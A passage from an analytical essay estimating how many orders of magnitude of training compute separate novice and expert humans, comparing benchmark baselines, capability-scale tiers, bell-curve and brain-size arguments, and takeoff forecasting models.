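The table omits 21.9% and 25% because neither has a finite width on an S-curve with this floor. For novices who score 34%, the choice of curve changes the width by up to 2.1 OOMs, about twice the 1 OOM gap between the two groups of specialists on the straight line. For novices one point above chance, it changes the width by 3.7 OOMs.

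The steeper S-curve agrees better with Epoch AI's measured slope, but it implies that scores rise by more than 21 points per OOM around the middle, where no model in Epoch AI's table has a compute estimate. General evidence on benchmark scores doesn't show which shape is right. On the combined capability scale used by Ho and colleagues, an S-curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% each accounted for about 87% of the variation in scores.

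The shape of the curve matters much less on MMLU, where each human score is close to that of a model with known training compute. An S-curve with a 25% floor that passes through the scores of the largest GPT-3 model and GPT-4 has *a* = 1.42 and gives a width of 2.7 OOMs, compared with 2.6 from straight lines.

### All benchmarks on one scale

The width of the novice-to-expert range can also be estimated from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's work, which placed groups of people on a single capability scale built from many benchmarks. The earlier version of the scale puts "Average Human" at 0.55, "Skilled Generalist" at 1.54, "Domain Expert" at 2.54 and "Top Performer" at 4.53. Ho and colleagues, whose method the lab extended, found that capability rises by 0.168 units per natural-log unit of compute when models share a training recipe. A tenfold increase in compute (one OOM) is 2.303 natural-log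 units, so it adds 0.168 × 2.303 = 0.387 capability units.

The distance from "Skilled Generalist" to "Domain Expert" is then 1.00 ÷ 0.387 = 2.6 OOMs, and the distance from "Average Human" to "Domain Expert" is 5.1 OOMs. These figures fall to 2.0 and 3.9 with the slope of 0.22 across all models with compute estimates, which includes some algorithmic progress. With the slope of 0.168, the distance from "Average Human" to "Top Performer" is 10.3 OOMs, but the strongest model in the lab's data, GPT-5, scored 2.81, so most of the last part of that distance is extrapolated.

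These widths aren't independent of the earlier ones, because the tiers are partly based on the same GPQA Diamond, MATH and MMLU scores. The floor problem also doesn't show up in them. Ho and colleagues use a curve that runs from 0% to 100%, with no allowance for guessing, so their method treats the out-of-field PhDs' 21.9% like any other score. They mention in a footnote that guessing on a four-option test gives 25% on average, but their equation doesn't include this.

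The two versions of the scale also don't match exactly. GPT-5's capability is 2.65 in Ho and colleagues' fit and 2.81 in the lab's, a difference equivalent to 0.4 orders of magnitude.

### Changing the people or changing the slope

Epoch AI's slopes are also uncertain. Refitting them to the models in its own tables gives much flatter slopes, and so does comparing models from the same family.

| Source of the slope | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 |
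|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's published trend | 12 | 17 |
| Straight line refitted to the models in Epoch AI's tables | 3.9 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3, from 8 to 70 billion parameters | 7.7 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1, from 70 to 405 billion parameters | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The refitted GPQA Diamond line uses the 14 models with at least 10²⁴ FLOP and has a standard error of 3.3 points. The MATH line uses all 12 models with a compute estimate and has a standard error of 7.4 points. Epoch AI probably fitted its published trends to more models, since it mentions later ones, such as DeepSeek-R1, that are missing from the tables.

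DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 account for much of the difference on GPQA Diamond. They scored 42% and 43% with only about 10²⁴ FLOP, and removing them more than doubles the slope of the refitted line, to 9.1.

The Llama comparisons come closer to measuring the effect of compute, because Meta trained the models in each pair in much the same way. They are still rough, because with 198 questions, each model's score has a standard error of about 3.5 points from luck, and the gains within the pairs were only 8 and 6 points on GPQA Diamond. The models also scored between 30% and 51%, where an S-curve is flatter than in the middle.

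The next table compares the effect of changing the people with the effect of changing the slope. For the first, it gives the difference between the widest and narrowest pairing for each benchmark in the first table, with the slope unchanged. On MMLU, this is the difference between the Mechanical Turk and Prolific workers on the GPT-3 to GPT-4 line. For the second, the pairing stays the same while the slope changes: guessing and OpenAI's recruits on GPQA Diamond, the PhD student and the medallist on MATH, and the Mechanical Turk workers and the exam estimate on MMLU.

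| Benchmark | Shift from changing the people | Change of slope | Shift from changing the slope | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 2.0 OOMs | 12 to 8.2 (average of the Llama pairs) | 1.7 OOMs | People, narrowly |
| GPQA Diamond | 2.0 OOMs | 12 to 3.9 (refitted line) | 7.8 OOMs | Slope |
| MATH | 1.5 OOMs | 17 to 11.1 (average of the Llama pairs) | 1.6 OOMs | About equal |
| MATH | 1.5 OOMs | 17 to 10.5 (refitted line) | 1.8 OOMs | Slope, narrowly |
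| MMLU | 1.2 OOMs | GPT-3 to GPT-4 line replaced by GPT-3's own slope | 0.9 OOMs | People, narrowly |
| MMLU | 1.2 OOMs | GPT-3 to GPT-4 line replaced by GPT-3's slope without worked examples | 2.4 OOMs | Slope |

Each change of slope in the table widens the human range. Changing the people chosen as novice and expert can widen or narrow it, and the available samples probably understate the possible change. If ordinary adults scored 10% on MATH, they would be 80 ÷ 17 = 4.7 OOMs from the medallist, 1.8 more than the PhD student is.

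If the trend is a straight line, an error in its slope changes every width on a benchmark by the same factor. The ambivalent MATH student therefore gives half the width the PhD student does whether the slope is 17 or 10 points per OOM. An analyst can compare two definitions of "novice" on the same benchmark without knowing the slope well, but needs a good estimate of it to say how many OOMs either definition implies.

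## Estimates built on an assumed human scale

Each width so far comes from two human scores on one benchmark. Some analysts instead assume a scale of human skill, such as ranked groups, a bell curve or a spread of brain sizes, and then place AI models on it. This gives a width even where nobody has tested novices and experts on the same questions, but the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions about people.

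### Five tiers from 14 scores

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab entered groups of people in a database of benchmark results as if they were AI models. Its method, from Ho and colleagues, assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each test-taker a capability, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. The lab sorted 14 human scores from ten technical and scientific benchmarks into five groups.

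| Tier | Fitted capability | Human scores in the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | Mechanical Turk workers on MMLU (34.5%); Mechanical Turk workers with at least a high-school education on ScienceQA (88.4%); the published human level on TriviaQA (79.7%) |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | Out-of-field PhDs on GPQA Diamond (21.9%); one doctoral student on MATH (40%); computer science students on OSWorld (72.4%); annotators with at least a bachelor's degree on GSM8K (96.8%) |
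| Domain Expert | 2.54 | Specialists on GPQA Diamond (81.2%); OpenAI's recruits on GPQA Diamond (69.7%); the estimate from exam statistics on MMLU (89.8%) |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | Eight teams' combined result on FrontierMath (35%); agreement between experts on PRBench Finance (79.6%) |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | Olympiad medallist on MATH (90%); top player on GeoBench (90%) |

The "Skilled Generalist" tier's single capability value has to fit both a below-chance score on GPQA Diamond and a nearly perfect score on GSM8K. Even the "Average Human" tier excludes part of the public, because the ScienceQA workers also had to pass qualification questions.

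The tiers also have few tests in common. GPQA Diamond has scores from both Skilled Generalists and Domain Experts, MATH from Skilled Generalists and Top Performers, and MMLU from Average Humans and Domain Experts. No benchmark in the table has scores from both Average Humans and Skilled Generalists. The 0.99-unit gap between them, equivalent to about 2.6 OOMs of training compute at the within-family slope used in the previous section, therefore depends on how difficult each group's tests were for AI models. The same is true of the much larger gap between Domain Experts and Top Performers.

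The lab estimates that AI models passed Average Humans in late 2022, Skilled Generalists in early 2024 and Domain Experts in 2025. One reader objected that the labels were misleading, since average people and experts still have jobs that AI can't do. The lab replied that a tier describes accuracy on closed-ended tests, which experts took with limited time.

### Average humans above experts

When the lab included all 38 benchmarks instead of only the 30 in its main analysis, the Average Human tier came out above both the Skilled Generalists and the Domain Experts.

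The reversal comes from how the method measures difficulty. It counts a benchmark as hard if AI models do badly on it, so ARC-AGI-1 counts as hard even though crowdworkers averaged 77% on its easier half. Anyone who does well on it therefore looks very capable. The lab had many such scores for ordinary people and hardly any for experts.

To check this explanation, the lab filled some of the gaps with its own extrapolated scores. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the Average Humans, but the Average Human tier was still too high. The lab thinks the remaining error comes from missing data, because no average people have taken the hard benchmarks.

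The main analysis leaves out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which is reasonable if the aim is to compare people and AI on technical work. But this choice determines the order of the tiers as well as their spacing. The distance from Average Human to Domain Expert is equivalent to about 5 orders of magnitude in the main analysis, but it is negative when all 38 benchmarks are included, which puts Domain Expert below Average Human.

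### Imposing the order in advance

The lab's second version, from September 2026, has nine human tiers and estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. The four are fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and legacy question answering (mostly older tests). The second version also corrects for guessing, which the first did not.

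The lab moved some of the same people to different tiers in this version.

| Human score | Tier in March | Tier in September |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad medallist on MATH, 90% | Top Performer | Domain Expert |
| Estimate from exam statistics on MMLU, 89.8% | Domain Expert | High School Top Performer |
| Science and engineering graduates on ARC-AGI-1, 98% | Committee of Skilled Generalists | Skilled Generalist |

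On MATH, the 50-point gap between the doctoral student and the medallist used to separate a Skilled Generalist from a Top Performer, and now separates a Skilled Generalist from a Domain Expert. On MMLU, the expert label now refers to an outstanding pupil. Both changes are defensible, but an analyst who quotes the gap "from generalist to expert" could get a different number from each version, even though no one retook a test.

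There is too little data to determine a single set of estimates for the four-ability model. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. The lab therefore added two assumptions. The first favors estimates in which each new AI model in a family is better than the last. The second fixes the order of many human tiers on every ability, so that Domain Experts are at least as good as Skilled Generalists, and a committee is at least as good as its members.

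The fixed order prevents the March anomaly, but the model's estimates can no longer provide evidence against that order. For example, the model must place experts level with or above generalists on abstract puzzles, although ARC Prize found no clear relationship between people's puzzle scores and their occupation or technical background.

The lab does not fix the size of the gaps, but fixing the order can still create a gap where none exists. Suppose two groups are equally able and the standard error of each group's estimated ability is 0.4 on the March scale. If the model discards every solution in which the "expert" group is lower, it will on average place that group 0.45 units above the other, equivalent to about 1.2 OOMs of training compute.

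Assuming the human ordering alone didn't improve the model's predictions of held-out scores, and separate runs still disagreed about what the four abilities were. The runs agreed only after the lab added the assumption about AI model families. These results are little evidence of whether the human ordering is correct, because nearly all the scores in the data come from AI models.

The final model still has two solutions that fit the scores equally well. In four of ten runs, the human tiers average 2.71 units lower on agentic capabilities than in the other six. That is about eight times the largest standard error the lab normally accepts for an AI model in its forecasts. In the majority solution, the best models had just reached the level of the Skilled Generalists in late August 2026. In the minority solution, they were about to pass every human tier. If all nine tiers moved down together,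 the width of the human range would stay the same, but its position relative to AI models would change substantially.

The scientific axis shows another limit of pooling. The lab finds that every model since 2023 is above the human baselines there, even though GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in mid-2023 and specialists scored 81%. This discrepancy probably comes from tests of recall across a whole field. On WMDP Chemistry, a test of hazardous knowledge, PhDs in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The lab says the result reflects breadth of recall more than ability to do science.

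### Standard deviations per order of magnitude

Redwood Research treats human skill as a bell curve rather than a series of levels. It estimates that every tenfold increase in effective compute moves a model up by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession, and also lets the developer run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. It describes the skill gain as perhaps a bit above 1 standard deviation, with "huge error bars".

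The main evidence is a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five exams. Redwood Research converted each model's percentile into standard deviations and took the difference. GPT-4's lead ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a university entrance test, to 1.9 on the Advanced Placement calculus exam, with an average of 1.2. Redwood Research estimates that the two models differ by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude in effective compute.

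In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median. Dividing 5 by each estimate gives the width of the range from median to best.

| Evidence | Standard deviations per OOM | OOMs from the median to the best of two million |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, reading and mathematics | 0.3–0.5 | 10–15 |
| GRE (graduate school entrance), quantitative | 0.7–1.0 | 5–7.5 |
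| LSAT (law school entrance) | 0.8–1.2 | 4.2–6.3 |
| GRE, verbal | 0.9–1.4 | 3.6–5.4 |
| Advanced Placement calculus | 1.3–1.9 | 2.6–3.9 |
| Redwood Research's overall estimate | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| The Go program AlphaGo Zero | 2–4 | 1.3–2.5 |
| Brain size and IQ | 2–6 | 0.8–2.5 |

The choice of exam alone changes the width from under 3 orders of magnitude to 15. Some of that spread has little to do with human skill. For example, GPT-4 was close to the maximum score on the GRE's verbal section, which limits how large its lead could be.

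Later models fit the overall estimate reasonably well. On Codeforces and the AIME math contest, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about one standard deviation better than the model before, and OpenAI said o3 used ten times the compute of o1. But for these models, Redwood Research counts only the compute for reasoning training, not the total. The percentiles also compare the models with contest entrants, a much narrower group than SAT candidates.

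AlphaGo Zero gives a faster rate. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, it went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat above the best. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations with a little under three times the compute, or around 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude. Comparing two points in a single run can exaggerate progress, because developers usually tune a run to do best at the end. Redwood Research notes that the final version used a larger network and apparently needed more compute to reach the same levels, and that Go programs crossed the human range more slowly than this rate implies.

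### Which bell curve

The size of a standard deviation depends on the group of people it is measured in. Redwood Research acknowledges that it takes standard deviations from broad populations, such as SAT candidates, and uses them to describe differences within a profession. It doesn't expect this to matter much compared with the other sources of error.

The effect can still be more than 1 OOM. If the two million professionals are the most able 5% of 40 million adults, selection narrows their spread, as it does for contest entrants. The best professional is then about 3.5 of the adult population's standard deviations above the median professional, instead of 5. At 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, the width falls from 4.2 to 2.9 OOMs.

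A model's position on the human scale also depends on which people it is compared with. GPT-4's bar exam result is 1.4 standard deviations lower when compared with candidates who passed than with February candidates. That difference equals about 1.2 OOMs at 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, and about 0.2 OOMs at 6 standard deviations per OOM.

The estimated rate of progress changes less. OpenAI's percentiles put GPT-4 about 2.6 standard deviations above GPT-3.5. On Martínez's bell curve for first-time candidates, which has a standard deviation of 35 points, the gap is 85 points, or 2.4 standard deviations. The rate can't be calculated relative to candidates who passed, because GPT-3.5 scored below the pass mark and its percentile is zero.

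Redwood Research also offers a rule based on rank, in which each OOM improves a model's position in a profession twentyfold, for example from 2,000th to 100th. Going from the median of two million people (rank one million) to the best then takes log(1,000,000) ÷ log(20) = 4.6 OOMs, close to the 4.2 from standard deviations. The two rules differ more near the top, where going from 1,000th to first takes 2.3 OOMs by rank and about 1.4 by standard deviations. Redwood Research suspects that the rank rule is more accurate for top humans and the standard deviation rule for AI beyond them. The choice of rule therefore affects a width more if it ends at an olympiad medallist than if it ends at an ordinary specialist.

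### Estimates from brain size

The bottom row of the table comes from comparing brains with AI models. According to Redwood Research, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. One standard deviation of brain size is about 12%, so a tenfold increase would be about 20 of them:

ln(10) ÷ ln(1.12) ≈ 20, and 20 × 0.3 = 6 standard deviations of IQ

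If training compute is proportional to brain size, that is 6 per order of magnitude (OOM) of compute. But developers who make a model ten times larger usually also train it on about ten times as much text, which takes 100 times the compute. That reduces the figure to 3 per OOM.

The result also depends on how many more connections a larger brain has. Redwood Research gives 5 standard deviations per OOM if connections grow with brain size at a rate halfway between proportional and quadratic. Its figure of 19% more connections in a brain 12% larger implies about 4 (0.3 × ln(10) ÷ ln(1.19)). All of these estimates extrapolate to a brain ten times the normal size from a correlation among brains that differ in size by tens of percent. Brain size may also be correlated with other causes of higher IQ, such as better health, in which case the true effect of size is smaller.

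tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, used a similar comparison to estimate the distance from the median person to the best of ten billion. The calculation starts with the number of neurons in the cortex, which varies between people with a standard deviation of 10–17%. Brain volume, a rough stand-in for neuron count, explains 5–15% of the variation in intelligence test scores. tickybob asked how much neuron counts would have to vary to produce all of the variation on their own.

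17% × (1 ÷ √0.05) = 76%

The best of ten billion people is about 6.5 standard deviations above the median on a bell curve, so that person would have

1 + 0.76 × 6.5 = 5.9 times

the median person's "effective" neurons. Making a language model six times larger takes about 36 times the training compute if its developers scale the data to match, and 36 times is about 1.5 OOMs.

tickybob calls this a toy model and says the result doesn't depend much on the 5%. That is correct as far as it goes. Using 15% instead gives 1.2 OOMs, and also using the lower 10% figure for neuron counts gives 0.9.

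The assumption of a bell curve matters more. A commenter, niplav, pointed out that if intelligence is the product of several factors, such as brain volume and the number of connections per neuron, it would follow a curve with a long upper tail. With the same 76% standard deviation, a log-normal curve puts the best of ten billion at about 80 times the median, and the width becomes 3.8 OOMs. tickybob replied that IQ scores are close to a bell curve, which suggests that the factors add up instead. Mo Putera and niplav answered that test publishers rescale the raw results to fit that shape, so IQ scores can't show whether the factors add or multiply.

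The bell curve also gives impossible values far below the median. With a standard deviation of 76%, about one person in eleven would be more than 1.3 standard deviations below the median and so have a negative number of effective neurons. The calculation therefore can't give a width that starts from a weak performer.

Another commenter, Raphael Roche, objects to using neuron counts at all. A language model has the same number of parameters before and after training, but only the trained one can do useful work. Roche argues that people likewise differ mostly in how their neurons are connected, which depends on both genes and experience.

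This objection matters especially for benchmark baselines. GPQA's specialists and its out-of-field PhDs presumably have similar-sized brains, and the specialists do better because they studied the subject. A width based on brain size leaves out the effect of studying, so it is unsurprisingly narrower than most of the benchmark widths in the previous section.

### The case for a wide range

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is large compared with the space below it. On almost any task, some people can do nothing, and on many tasks the best people are several times better than the mediocre. A 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often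 produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of entrants scored zero and one person scored 100.

AI Impacts also looked at how long AI took to cross the human range in games.

| Game | Lower human | Upper human | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of 1300 | World champion, about 2800 | About 40 years |
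| Checkers | Respectable amateur (1952) | Second-highest-rated player ever (1994) | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner | Near the top professionals | About 25 years for most of the range |
| Jeopardy! | Weaker champions | Best champion (2011) | 2–3 years |

The people at the lower end aren't comparable. AI Impacts puts a chess beginner's rating at about 800, so the table's 40 years for chess leave out the first 500 rating points. The Jeopardy! record starts with people who had already won on the show. AI Impacts estimates that the full distance from a beginner would be at least four times as great, and so would take a decade or more to cross.

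Years also don't convert directly into training compute. The older chess and checkers programs used hand-written rules and searched through possible moves, so nearly all their computation happened during play. If computing power doubled every two years, it would grow by about 6 orders of magnitude in 40 years, but that growth would be in computation per move. AI Impacts also acknowledges that most of its cases are board games.

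The productivity figures depend on the measure. In 1935, the psychologist David Wechsler compared people on abilities with natural units, such as running speed, and found that the best of a thousand was often only two to three times as good as the worst. Research output may vary more because small advantages at each stage of a project multiply. Neither ratio measures how much more compute an AI model would need to go from matching the worst person to matching the best.

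AI Impacts makes a similar point about its own evidence. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would vary in ability whether or not intelligence was hard to improve. AI Impacts compares these mutations to breaking random parts of a machine, which often makes the machine worse but doesn't show how hard it would be to make a better one.

### The lower and upper human in takeoff models

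Takeoff models forecast how quickly AI will go from economically important to far beyond human ability. Each needs a starting point and an end point, which often serve as proxies for novice and expert.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines both points by tasks. At the lower point, AI can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. At the upper point, it can readily perform all of them as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to use the AI and could do so within a year. Davidson calls the 20% "fairly arbitrary". The distance between the points doesn't measure the width of the human range, because the share of tasks changes while the human standard stays the same.

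Davidson's best guess for that distance is 4 orders of magnitude of effective compute, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. Differences between humans are one of several pieces of evidence he uses. He estimates that a 10% larger brain adds about 5 IQ points, so a tenfold increase would add about 120, which he considers enough to cross the gap. A tenfold increase in brain size corresponds to 1 or 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, depending on how the two are matched.

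An increase of 120 IQ points is 8 standard deviations, more than the gap between the median person and the best of ten billion in tickybob's model. The same reasoning gives 0.6 to 1.2 OOMs for the 5 standard deviations between a median professional and the best of two million. The differences between successive AI models suggest about 5 OOMs, and Davidson gives them more weight because AI may do some jobs well long before it can do others.

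*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, connects the two definitions more directly. If the least able people can do 20% of jobs, an AI as smart as they are would meet the lower threshold. Judging by brain size, less than one order of magnitude separates them from the smartest people. But the summary also notes that AI could already write coherent essays with good spelling, which some of those people can't, so a scale of human ability may be the wrong guide.

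The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures AI ability using the gap between the median and the best humans. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a "superhuman AI researcher" matches the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill called research taste. The next research milestone is an AI that exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the median and the best researcher at an AI company. The model defines superintelligence the same way across nearly all cognitive tasks, using the gap between the median professional and the best humans.

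A wider human range therefore pushes the later milestones further away. Suppose the best researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, where the model assumes 3.7 times the median's research taste. If an AI gains 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, it would need 2.6 OOMs to go from the median to the best, and another 5.2 to reach the next milestone. If it gains 4 per OOM, it would need 0.8 OOMs and then another 1.6.

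The developers estimated how fast AI improves at research taste from how quickly AI has crossed the human range on various measures in the past. They attribute most of the difference between this takeoff forecast and their earlier one to this rate. In the earlier forecast, each doubling in the speed of AI research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new one, if better research taste were the only source of progress, each doubling would take about 1.2 times as long in the median case, although doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations. The choice of people at each end of the human range can therefore affect whether the forecast has doublings getting faster or slower.

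The model's timeline for automating coding also depends on METR's time horizons. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, notes that the people METR timed on longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those it timed on shorter ones. If the more skilled group works twice as fast, long horizons are one doubling too short, or about four months of progress at the recent pace. Kokotajlo guesses that the problem doesn't make a huge difference in practice.
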